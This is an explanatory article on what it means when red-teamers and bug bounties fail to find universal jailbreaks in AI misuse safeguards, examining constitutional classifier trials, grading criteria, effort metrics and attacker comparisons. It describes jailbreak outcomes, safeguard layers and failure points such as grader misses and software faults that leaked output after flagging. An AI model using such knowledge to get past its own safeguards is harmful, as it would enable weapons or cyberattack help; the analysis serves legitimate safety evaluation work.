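# What it shows when red-teamers fail to break an AI model's misuse safeguards

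## Misuse safeguards, universal jailbreaks and the claim that none was found

Misuse safeguards are measures that stop users of an AI model from getting harmful help from it, such as instructions for making a weapon or working code for a cyberattack. The companies that build the most capable models have people attack these safeguards, usually before release. A red team is a group of people, or a set of programs, that a developer engages to break the safeguards and find weaknesses before attackers do. In a bug bounty, which has the same purpose, the developer pays outsiders for each qualifying break they report. When such an exercise ends without a serious break, developers often publish that result and the hours spent as evidence that the model is safe enough to release.

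The launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is a typical case. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that an external bug bounty had produced no "universal jailbreak" in over 1,000 hours of testing. Three days later, the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reported that government testers, private organisations and internal teams had together spent thousands of hours testing and also found none. Readers can take such reports to mean several different things, most of which go well beyond what the testers saw.

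### The layers of a safeguard

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the UK government body that tests advanced models. Its paper *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* defines misuse safeguards as technical interventions that prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions. In practice, developers use several of them together.

The innermost layer is the model's own training. Developers train it to decline dangerous requests, then measure how often it does. OpenAI reports that on its own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests for disallowed help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

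Classifiers are smaller AI systems around the model that check what the user asks and what the model answers, and block whatever they flag. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity or biology, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" annoys legitimate users, but it means that an attacker who gets just past the boundary usually obtains something harmless. Because the classifiers run separately from the model, getting past the model's refusals does not switch them off, Anthropic told SecurityWeek.

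Other layers apply to users and accounts. Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic from Fable 5 so that its staff can spot attacks that stretch over many requests. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra describes training the model to refuse more readily when the company has flagged a user as potentially high risk. Access controls limit who can use a model. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of vetted partners.

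Red teams seldom test all of a developer's safeguards. The policy research organisation GovAI notes in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* that current evaluations largely cover model-level safeguards and leave out access controls and monitoring after release. A red team that breaks the model and its classifiers has therefore not yet broken everything in an attacker's way. Likewise, even a thousand hours of failed attempts against the classifiers would not show whether the monitoring works.

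### Jailbreaks, narrow and universal

A jailbreak is an input or strategy that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by how much they unblock. A minor jailbreak unblocks only behaviour within the safety margin, a narrow harmful one unblocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unblocks an entire class of dangerous behaviours.

A universal jailbreak is one reusable strategy that works on all or most of the harmful requests in a set. The number of requests it must work on varies from test to test. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, requires success on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain, such as chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) requires detailed answers to all eight of its target queries, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which reports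 the company's earlier classifier trials, required them for all ten queries in its bug bounty. The launch post for Fable 5 gives no number and defines a universal jailbreak as anything that lets a user interact with the model as if it had no safeguards. Two developers who each report that nobody found a universal jailbreak may therefore be using different definitions.

Universal jailbreaks matter because of the kind of harm that worries developers most. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing, Xander Davies ties the term to harmful processes that need many interactions with a model, as opposed to a single toxic reply. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would have to ask about one step after another, and ask again when something failed. If every new question needed a new jailbreak, the attacker would have to keep finding them, and each round of blocked attempts would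 give the developer another chance to notice the account. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker can find one and reuse it for every question.

This reasoning weakens as an attacker needs fewer answers, and it fails when one answer is enough. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks makes breadth one of four scores, but it lets assessors raise the final rating when a single output is grave enough by itself. The draft's example is a critical, hard-to-find vulnerability in widely used software, which would count even if the technique that produced it were narrow or unreliable. A draft from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also scores breadth separately from the capability an attacker gains, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. When a single output could do the harm, whether anyone obtained it matters more than whether anyone found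 a universal jailbreak.

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic, unable to verify nationality, suspended it for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that the bypass was minor and that several weaker models could do the same. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported instead that the workaround opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. The dispute was about how broad the bypass was. Customers lost the model for more than two weeks even though, by Anthropic's account, no universal jailbreak had been found.

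### When the claim carries weight

If a model cannot help anyone do serious damage, it hardly matters whether its safeguards hold. Its developer can argue for release on the grounds that the model lacks the knowledge or ability to be dangerous, even without safeguards. AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* treats this as an alternative to an argument based on safeguards.

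As models improve, developers can no longer argue that they are safe because they lack dangerous capabilities. In its system card for the Fable and Mythos models, the technical report that accompanied the launch, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Fable 5 is the same underlying model, so Anthropic could not tell the public that it lacked this capability, only that ordinary users would be unable to reach it. Evidence from people who had tried and failed to reach it became a large part of the case for release.

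Other developers are in the same position or approaching it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published policies on how they will test for and mitigate severe risks, including through deployment safeguards. But according to GovAI, the field has no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work.

AISI has proposed a procedure for getting from test results to a decision. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for a developer:

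1. State the requirements. The developer turns a policy such as "users may not use the model for cyberattacks" into a requirement on the safeguards, namely that they must prevent such use. AISI recommends adding which attackers the developer has in mind and what it assumes about them.
2. Establish a safeguards plan. The developer lists what it will deploy: system safeguards, which stop a user who has access from getting harmful behaviour; access safeguards, which keep dangerous users out; and maintenance safeguards, which keep the others effective over time. Protection against theft of the model falls outside the scheme.
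3. Document the evidence that the safeguards suffice. Red-team results belong here, alongside tests on fixed datasets of requests and automated attacks. AISI wants third parties, such as bug bounty platforms or red-teaming firms, either to gather this evidence or to assess what the developer has gathered.
4. Plan regular reassessment, since new jailbreaks appear after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the reassessment plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on meeting them.

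A red team's failure to break the safeguards is one of several pieces of evidence at step 3, and its value depends on the requirement the developer wrote at step 1. If the requirement names a well-funded criminal group as the attacker, two weeks of failed attempts by hobbyists are only weak evidence that the safeguards meet it. If the developer never named an attacker, nobody can check whether the red team resembled one. The decision at step 5 also needs more than a test result, because safeguards that held during the test may fail a few months later.

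Such a procedure can produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, works through one for a hypothetical developer.

### Four readings of one sentence

Suppose a developer writes that no universal jailbreak was found in N hours. A reader might take away any of the following, which run from the strongest claim to the weakest:

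1. No universal jailbreak exists.
2. Universal jailbreaks are rare among the attacks that someone could try.
3. Finding one costs more than some amount of time or money.
4. These people, under these rules, did not find one in N hours.

Only the last is an observation. The others are inferences, and each needs premises that the hours alone do not supply.

Hardly anyone in the field claims that no universal jailbreak exists. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will make the model disregard them. As reported, the proof gives no method for finding that prompt, and a prompt that defeats the guardrails once may not work as a reusable strategy, so the proof does not quite show that every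 model has a universal jailbreak. Test results are more discouraging. Davies said that his team had jailbroken every model it had tried to test, and the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also records vulnerabilities in every system tested. Anthropic said that someone would likely find universal jailbreaks eventually, in the same statement that reported no tester had found one.

The claim that universal jailbreaks are rare is more modest, but it requires specifying a pool of possible attacks and a way of sampling from it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* does something like this for ordinary jailbreaks. It reports each model's "chance of a break within one attempt", which on its chemical-weapons benchmark is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Those rates cover the attacks that Gray Swan runs. They apply to all the attacks people might devise only if Gray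 Swan's attacks are representative of them, and nobody has a full list to compare against.

Developers more often aim to make jailbreaks expensive. The launch post for Fable 5 states the goal of making any remaining jailbreaks so slow and expensive that the company can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. Vassilev also wants finding new exploits to cost more than attackers can spend. An advantage of this goal is that testers can measure the cost when a search succeeds. FAR.AI needed roughly $58 to find a universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its search found none on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and it reported the cost as "above $14,200", a lower limit that would rise if further searching also failed.

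A lower limit of this kind applies only to the team that produced it. FAR.AI combined publicly documented techniques, and a team with unpublished ones might pay more or much less. The result also depends on the target. Davies reported that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes to jailbreak the same model on other harmful ones. "More than $14,200" is close to an observation about FAR.AI's own spending, but it is an inference about what a criminal group would have to spend.

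A finding that no universal jailbreak was found applies only to the people who took part, the layers of safeguards they faced and what the graders would have accepted as a break. It can also leave out how close anyone came. In the Fable 5 launch post, Anthropic disclosed that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak within a brief initial testing window. A reader told only that no one had succeeded would have missed what is probably the most informative result in that paragraph of the post.

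### Why a search is not a random sample

If someone checks a large random sample of cases and finds nothing, they can reasonably conclude that there is little to find. Red-teamers search for jailbreaks rather than sampling attacks at random, so their failure to find a universal jailbreak doesn't by itself show that such jailbreaks are rare.

The owner could sample the house by picking several hundred spots on a floor plan at random and looking only there. This would be a poor way to find a key, but because every spot had the same chance of being picked, finding no keys would let her say with some confidence that keys do not lie on any large share of the floor.

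In practice, she tries the hall table, then her coat, then the bag she carried yesterday, choosing each place based on what she found in the last. Twenty looks like this can be far more informative than twenty random ones, because she started where keys usually are. They can also be far less informative if, for example, fifteen of them were in the same coat, since she would have learned almost as much from one thorough look. If she never thought of the garden shed, no amount of searching indoors is evidence about whether the key is there. Her failure to find the key is even weaker evidence that her son would fail, because he remembers where he dropped it and can walk straight there.

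Red-teamers start from techniques they know, pursue whatever partly works and drop what doesn't, so in a thousand hours they may try many separate ideas or only variations on a few.

The two procedures can give very different results on the same model. When FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of 1,000 randomly assembled attacks (1.8%) were universal jailbreaks, compared with 231 of 500 attacks composed by experts (46%). Someone who saw only the random attacks could have concluded that universal jailbreaks were rare on that model. That was true of the random pool, but an expert would have expected to find one within a few attempts.

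## Checking what would have counted as a break

Red-teamers fail when nobody meets the trial's success criterion, so what their failure shows depends on what the organisers would have accepted as a break. Anthropic has published three trials of the same kind of safeguard in enough detail for an outsider to check what would have counted. Someone found a universal jailbreak in the second trial, but nobody did in the first or third.

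Anthropic calls the safeguard a constitutional classifier. The company writes rules about which content to allow or block, has a language model generate many example conversations from those rules, and trains classifiers on the examples. In each trial, it gave participants a fixed list of harmful questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and asked them to find a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all of them.

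| | First trial | Public demo | Third trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Published early 2025, after two months of testing | 3–10 February 2025 | Published January 2026 |
| System tested | Prototype classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers, version not specified | Constitutional Classifiers++ on Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Questions | 10, on CBRN weapons | 8, on chemical weapons | 8, on CBRN weapons |
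| Detail required | Half an unguarded model's score | Enough overlap with an unguarded model's answer, as judged by Claude | Half an unguarded model's score |
| Participants | 405 invited, 183 active | 339 | Not stated |
| Effort | About 4,720 hours | About 3,700 hours, over 300,000 chats | About 1,736 hours, 198,000 attempts |
| Reward | Up to $15,000 per report; $95,000 paid in total | $10,000 and $20,000 prizes; $55,000 paid in total | Up to $35,000 |
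| Outcome | No universal jailbreak | One universal, one borderline | None passed all eight questions; one passed more than five |

### Half the detail of an unguarded model

A model under attack often gives a vague or partial reply, so the organisers of the first trial needed a rule for when it had really answered. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes how they built one:

1. They put each question several times to a version of the model without safety training.
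2. A language model picked out the key points of those answers and merged them into a checklist.
3. A second language model, the grader, counted how many of the points a participant's answer covered. The answer passed if it covered at least half as many as the unguarded model did on average.

For one question, the checklist had twelve points, and the unguarded model covered 9.2 of them on average, so five points were enough to pass.

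None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. Anthropic then applied a stricter standard that required an answer to match the full detail of the unguarded model's answer. No report met that standard on more than five questions, and no participant met it on more than six, even when all of that participant's reports were combined.

The full-detail result is weaker evidence than it looks because Anthropic paid as soon as an answer reached half the detail. A participant with seven passing answers earned more by working on an eighth question than by improving the seven. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that participants might have found more powerful attacks with sufficient incentives.

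Anthropic also argued that the half-detail figures overstate the danger. Its researchers read the highest-scoring reports and found that many answers earned checklist points without giving usable instructions, some because they were very long. This kind of checklist measures whether an answer mentions the right things, but someone following the answer also needs it to be correct. Some jailbreaks make the model less capable. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic reports that one attack cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%.

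The researchers also replayed a random tenth of the participants' queries against models with different protections. About 16% of these queries produced a passing answer from a model with no safety training and no classifiers, compared with about 14% with safety training alone and 0.5% once both classifiers were added. The researchers think the first figure is so low because participants had changed what their questions asked in order to get them past the safeguards. If so, the classifiers indirectly caused some of these failures, because they made the plain questions useless. But roughly five in six of the queries would have failed against a model with no safeguards, so a large number of failed attempts is weaker evidence that the safeguards work than it seems.

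Anthropic's figure of "over 3,000 hours" is the low end of an estimate. The company estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, from usage logs calibrated against the hours 69 participants reported. It warned that participants may have overstated their hours.

### The public demo

Anthropic opened the demo to the public on the day it announced the first trial's results. Participants worked through eight levels, each with a question on chemical weapons. No one got past the classifiers on all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants, one of them a team of two, did so on the sixth and seventh days.

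Anthropic judged that one of the four had used a universal jailbreak. It classed another as borderline because that participant had to feed in parts of the answer to pass the last question and rework the strategy for some of the others. The remaining two also got detailed answers to every question, but they used several separate jailbreaks, according to *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, an account by HackerOne, the bug bounty company that worked with Anthropic on the contest.

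It is tempting to treat the two trials as an experiment in which a larger crowd found what a smaller one had missed. They differed in too many ways for that:

- **System.** Anthropic's post on the demo does not specify which version of the classifiers participants faced, and the questions covered a narrower subject.
- **Feedback.** For most of the first trial, participants could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed. In the demo, an automatic grader gave them quick feedback as they worked.
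- **Money.** The first trial paid for partial success. The demo offered nothing for the first two days, and after that advertised prizes only for passing all eight levels.
- **Headcount.** The first trial counted people as active if they had made at least 15 queries and run into the classifiers at least three times. A chart of the demo's results shows 339 people passing the first question, the same number as the total, which suggests that the total leaves out anyone who never got that far.

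A reader who knew only the hours, about 4,720 and 3,700, would have had no reason to expect different outcomes.

The demo also shows how quickly a claim of this kind can go out of date. The Decoder reported that on 9 February Anthropic's Jan Leike announced that someone had passed all eight levels, after some 300,000 messages and 3,700 hours, but that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. Four days later Anthropic announced that somebody had found one. Either the winning team finished after Leike's post, or it had already finished and Anthropic had not yet ruled on its method. If Anthropic had closed the demo a few days earlier, it could have reported that a few thousand hours of searching had produced no universal jailbreak.

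### The third trial and its predecessors

The classifiers in the third trial were the first of the three sets that Anthropic presented as ready for everyday use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* defines a "high-risk vulnerability" as an attack that passes on more than five of the eight questions at half detail. Participants found one after 30 hours of work, and no attack passed on all eight questions.

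The 198,000 attempts include only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. Anthropic set this threshold to exclude anyone using the programme for other purposes. Leaving queries out raises the number of vulnerabilities per attempt, so the filter doesn't make the classifiers look more robust. However, it could remove the attempts of a red-teamer skilled enough to trigger them only rarely.

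The same paper gives results for three earlier designs. The first checked questions and answers separately. The second, an "exchange classifier", checked each answer together with its question. The third added a low-compute classifier that screened every exchange and passed only suspicious ones to a better classifier.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Passed all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
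| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production (third trial) | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The production design had the fewest vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, the paper's main measure, but it also faced the fewest attempts. Participants found four universal jailbreaks, attacks that passed all eight questions, in 695,000 attempts on the oldest design. At that rate, they would have found about one in the 198,000 attempts on the production design. Finding none is therefore only slight evidence that the production design resists universal jailbreaks better than the oldest one.

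Anthropic also changed the rules before testing the two-stage design. It replaced four of the eight questions, showed participants the old questions with their checklists, raised the top reward to $35,000 and moved money towards attacks that worked on more questions. Several of these changes should have helped participants, but the new questions could have made the task easier or harder. In the first trial, four reports passed on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest, so replacing half the questions can change the results considerably even if the classifiers stay the same.

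A footnote to the two-stage result reports that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that design, with substantial effort and automated tools. "None in 569,000 attempts" was true of the bounty but would have been badly misleading as a description of the design. A reader therefore needs to ask whether a developer knows of breaks found outside its headline exercise.

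### The same attempts under different criteria

Anthropic has defined universal jailbreaks in several ways. *Constitutional Classifiers* requires success on the "vast majority" of queries in a domain, while a footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* requires only a majority. The rules of Anthropic's standing bounty, *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, describe a technique that works "regardless of the input prompt". In practice, all three trials required success on every question in the list.

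These differences can determine whether an attack counts as a break. The best attack in the third trial passed on more than five of the eight questions but not all of them, so it passed on six or seven. The table applies four criteria to that attack, all of which use the half-detail rule to judge each answer.

| Criterion | Passes needed out of eight | Verdict on the third trial |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of the questions | 5 | Break found |
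| More than five (Anthropic's "high-risk") | 6 | Break found |
| More than 75% (FAR.AI's leaderboard) | 7 | Depends on whether the attack passed six or seven |
| All of them | 8 | Failed search |

Anthropic summarised the trial as "no universal jailbreak yet discovered". That is correct if a universal jailbreak must work on every question, but incorrect by the definition in the footnote of its own paper. Anthropic did disclose the high-risk vulnerability in the same summary, which lets readers see the difference.

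The first trial was similar. Nine reports had passing answers to at least seven of the ten questions, so a rule requiring only seven would have raised the number of breaks from zero to as many as nine. The number could be lower because a single report could combine the output of several prompts. Anthropic also doubted that many of the high-scoring answers were useful.

What counts as a break also depends on how much detail an answer must contain. In its automated tests, *Constitutional Classifiers* counted an answer as a break if it addressed the question and covered at least a quarter of what the unguarded model covered. On the twelve-point checklist, that would mean three points instead of five. An answer with four points could therefore count as a break in the automated tests but fall short of the five-point threshold used elsewhere in the paper.

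The right criterion depends on the attacker. Requiring every answer makes sense if the attacker needs every step and can't get any of them elsewhere. Requiring fewer is more appropriate when the attacker is a trained chemist who lacks two steps out of ten. AISI's advice to name the attacker first applies here, because without a named attacker there is no basis for choosing between requiring six answers and requiring eight.

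### How the developer reports partial breaks

A pass mark shows only whether an attack met the threshold, so a developer should also publish how many questions each attack passed, and at what level of detail. Anthropic did this for the first trial. It also added up each participant's reports, reasoning that real attackers can combine jailbreaks.

The danger of an attacker getting six answers out of ten depends on what they can do without the other four. Anthropic's researchers sketched a model of a harmful process with many steps. At each step, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer and otherwise gets partial information. They concluded that when there are many steps, the classifiers could cut the help an attacker gets by several orders of magnitude. In the simplest version, an attacker who needs ten detailed answers has a 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, chance of getting them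 all.

The 0.6% figure assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. The researchers call this a simplification, and the gap between easy and hard questions in their own results contradicts it. The figure also assumes that a missing answer stops the attacker, but someone who can find the missing steps in a textbook, or try a different jailbreak on them, has a far higher chance of success than 0.6%.

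The two demo participants who used several jailbreaks are harder to classify. They got detailed answers to all eight questions, which is all an attacker would want. The argument for counting them separately is that someone who needs a new jailbreak for each question gives the developer more chances to notice. But Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged during the demo so that people could find breaks in them, so the demo couldn't show whether those extra chances would have helped Anthropic stop an attacker.

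### Whether users face the system that red-teamers attacked

The prototype in the first trial refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic called this rate impractical and then built a version that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. The new version blocked over 95% of a large set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone, but the first trial's participants had never attacked it.

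The 3,000 hours of red-teaming and the 0.38% refusal figure in the abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers* come from different systems. Red-teamers spent those hours on a system that was too strict to release, and the 0.38% was measured on its successor. The abstract gives the two numbers within a few lines of each other, so a hurried reader could easily conclude that one system achieved both.

Later results suggest that the distinction mattered. The oldest design in the 2026 comparison uses the same two-classifier plan as the prototype, but with looser settings, so it refused only 0.073% of ordinary traffic. Red-teamers found four attacks that worked on all eight questions, and each took 27 hours on average. The questions, rewards and number of attempts had also changed, so the looser settings may not be the only reason the attacks succeeded. Still, the version that people could use clearly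 did not match the prototype's record.

The third trial is closer to the real product because Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic, using the same classifiers that the red-teamers had attacked. Even so, a result for one model's classifiers may not hold for the next model. Anthropic's researchers argue that the classifiers matter much more than the model behind them. If they are right, retraining the classifiers or loosening the threshold is more likely to invalidate the result than putting a new model behind the old classifiers.

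Developers also run bounties on unreleased safeguards. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a bounty of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased classifier system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Testing early is sensible, because the developer can still fix what people find. But the developer should confirm that it shipped the same classifiers with the same settings before anyone cites such a result in favour of the released product.

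A system can also fail outside the part that the developer meant to test. One report in the first trial looked like a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a software fault that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (perhaps a hundred words) after the classifier had flagged an answer, and did not count it as a break of the classifiers. That exclusion is reasonable in a paper about classifiers but would not be in a claim about a product, because an attacker can exploit a fault in any component. *Constitutional Classifiers++* draws a similar lesson from later testing, in which faults in the surrounding software again worked as jailbreaks.

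Sometimes the real product is better protected than the version that was tested. Anthropic pointed out that outside the demo it could watch for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, and update the classifiers when it found a weakness. A criminal would also have no grader to tell them which answers were good. So a test result may not apply to the product, whether or not the testers found a break.

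### When the organisers fixed the criterion

Suppose the best attack in a trial succeeds on six of eight questions. A developer who picks the criterion afterwards can require success on all eight and report a failed search, or require success on most and report a break. Nothing in Anthropic's papers suggests it chose its criterion this way, but readers can rule this out only if the developer wrote the criterion down before the first attempt.

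The three trials differ in how clearly they set out beforehand what would count as a break. Participants in the first were told in advance that their pay would depend on how many of the ten questions they got answered. In the demo, Anthropic used contest guidelines to decide whether a jailbreak was universal, but it announced the prizes two days after the start. Before the two-stage test, it clarified to participants that a universal jailbreak should produce detailed, actionable answers across many questions.

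Some attacks have to be judged after the fact, because few people would think to write a rule in advance about a participant who supplies part of the answer. "Borderline" was probably a fair description of that attack. A reader can still ask for a dated copy of the rules that includes the number of questions, the pass mark, the retries allowed and the name of whoever decides doubtful cases. If the questions are too sensitive to publish, the bounty platform or a government institute could hold the copy.

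### How often the grader misses a break

A grader can wrongly count a useless answer as a break, as Anthropic believed its checklists often did in the first trial, or it can fail to count a harmful one. The first mistake makes a developer's claim that nobody found a break more cautious, because it inflates the number of breaks, but the second can make the claim false, because a real break may go uncounted.

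After the demo, Anthropic published figures on its grader, which was a language model. The grader had refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and about 10% of those for the fourth question. About 1% of the refusals on the fourth question would have been passes under a better procedure. Across all submissions, 0.26% would have had a different outcome if Anthropic had run the grader again. Most users who ran into the problem tried again. Anthropic regraded the submissions of the two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth.

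The 0.26% error rate is a share of all submissions, and most submissions in such a contest are presumably real failures. The relevant figure is the share of real passes that the grader rejected, which could be much higher. A grader that wrongly fails 26 of 10,000 submissions misses 1.3% of the real passes if there are 2,000 of them, and 26% if there are only 100. Anthropic's figures aren't enough to tell which case is closer to the truth, or how many of the changed outcomes would have become passes.

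Small grading errors also add up when an attack has to pass on every question. If a grader passes a good answer 97% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will pass all eight answers of a real universal jailbreak only 78% of the time. At 90% per answer, the figure falls to 43%. Retries help a lot with random mistakes, but not if the grader consistently misgrades a certain kind of answer, such as one in an unusual format. This is why the first trial asked participants to submit decoded versions of their results.

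The number of breaks counted also depends on which submissions people check by hand. Reviewers tend to look at the apparent successes, because those are expensive and embarrassing for the developer. In the first trial, Anthropic reran the grading when a participant's answers had passed on at least two questions, and its researchers examined the top reports closely. If nobody checks the failures as closely, corrections can only reduce the number of breaks. Regrading the two near misses in the demo was a useful exception, though it left out the other failures.

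A developer can measure the miss rate by taking answers that experts have judged harmful, converting them into the forms that red-teamers tend to produce, and counting how many the grader fails to flag. FAR.AI has measured its own grader's errors. If a developer reports a failed search without a miss rate, readers have to assume that its grader would have recognised a break.

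## Comparing the red-teamers with the attackers they stand for

A grader can only judge the attacks that someone submits. Even with a perfect grader, a failed search is weak evidence about real attackers if they would have more skill, time or tools than the red-teamers had. Developers usually summarize the search effort as total hours, which leaves out most of these differences.

### What the total hours leave out

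Suppose two developers each report 1,000 hours of red-teaming. One had 100 people spend ten hours each, and the other had ten people spend 100 hours each. If a newcomer needs six hours to learn how the system behaves, the first developer got 400 hours of informed searching and the second got 940, though the first drew on the ideas of ten times as many people. *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) treats the effort of learning a product as an entry cost, since a tester learns the product once and can use that knowledge in every later search.

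Software bounties offer some evidence on how much those extra people help. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public bounty programmes on HackerOne. A programme with twice as many participants had about 2.1 times as many rewarded bugs, but few participants found many bugs in the same programme. The fitted curve implies that for every 100 people who found a first bug in a programme, about 28 found a second and one or two found a tenth. Rewards rose for later bugs, but not fast enough to make up for the falling odds, so people did better by moving to another programme. Maillart and colleagues conclude that each person has a particular mix of skills and soon runs out of bugs in a given product that those skills can find. They advise organisers to focus on recruiting newcomers rather than keeping people who have already done well.

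This result may not carry over fully to jailbreaks. Ordinary software has many bugs, some of them easy to find, whereas a well-defended model may have only a few universal jailbreaks that only a persistent specialist would find. Popular companies may also attract more participants and, for unrelated reasons, have more bugs. The study had no data on time spent, so it can't show whether people ran out of ideas or lost interest. Still, the result is a good reason to ask how many people were active as well as how many hours they spent.

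The hours red-teamers spend are also hard to measure. Participants may overstate their time, and logs don't record time spent thinking, reading or practising on another model. Even after combining participants' reports with logs, Anthropic could only estimate a wide range for its first trial.

The work is also usually divided unevenly among participants. In the HackerOne data, a few people found many bugs and most found few. If the pattern among the more productive participants held for everyone, the top fifth would have found slightly over half of all the bugs. Red-team hours may be just as uneven, and fewer than half of the people Anthropic invited to its first trial were active. When a few people do most of the searching, the headcount is a poor guide to how many approaches the group tried. A developer can address this by publishing the median hours per person and the share of total hours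 worked by the busiest few.

It also matters when people did the work. On the HackerOne programmes, the typical number of finds per week fell to about 40% of its first-week level by the tenth week, and to about 20% by the end of a year. New programmes drew people away from old ones. In the simplest model that Maillart and colleagues fitted, each extra programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to every existing programme. So if a bounty has been open for six months with no reports in the last three, the safeguards may have improved, or the participants may have gone elsewhere.

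Developers increasingly report machine effort too, and nobody has a sensible way to add it to human hours. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used over 700,000 hours of computing, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's A100 chip, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, about as much as 80 such chips could do in a year. With the best jailbreak the search found, the model solved 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks with the safeguards on, and 0% after OpenAI added further protections. The 0% applies only to that jailbreak, and AISI found other universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of its own testing, often within hours. Even a very large automated search had therefore missed attacks that a different team would try.

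One reason is that searchers repeat themselves and each other. Ozment points out that testers who share the same rules of thumb tend to find the same flaws first. When a search succeeds, the organisers can see the repetition in duplicate reports, but when it fails, they can't see it from the total effort alone. Some repetition is deliberate. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, which is a good way to check that old flaws are still fixed but adds no new ideas to the search. A developer that keeps logs could group the attempts by strategy and report how many distinct strategies people tried.

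### Skill and knowledge of the subject

Someone attacking a model's biology safeguards has to be able to get past them and know enough biology to tell whether the answer is useful. For its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), OpenAI invited people with experience in AI red-teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk, so a single entrant might have had only one of these abilities, though a team could have combined them. A developer that reports using "expert red-teamers" should therefore specify what they were expert in.

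Formal qualifications are a poor guide to jailbreaking skill. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the best performer on the company's original public contest platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the pool of people able and willing to red-team the most advanced models has since shrunk, because testing AI agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. He also thought an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience. Fredrikson was then promoting a contest with $300,000 in prizes, so he had a reason to stress both the shortage and how easy it is to join.

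If he is right about the shortage, developers may be drawing on many of the same people. Failed searches at three companies would then be weaker evidence than three independent searches, because none of them would include a technique that these people don't know. If he is also right about how quickly people learn, a novice attacker may not remain a novice for long.

### Which way each difference points

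When red-teamers fail to break a model's safeguards, some differences between them and real attackers make the safeguards look more robust than they are in real use, while others make them look less robust.

| How real attackers may differ from the red team | Effect on a failed search |
|---|---|
| There are more of them, with ideas no red-teamer had | Overstates robustness |
| They have months or years after release | Overstates robustness |
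| They share what works | Overstates robustness |
| They use AI to search on a larger scale | Overstates robustness |
| They have less skill or subject knowledge | Understates robustness |
| They cannot see why an attempt failed | Understates robustness |
| They lose accounts after suspicious requests | Understates robustness |

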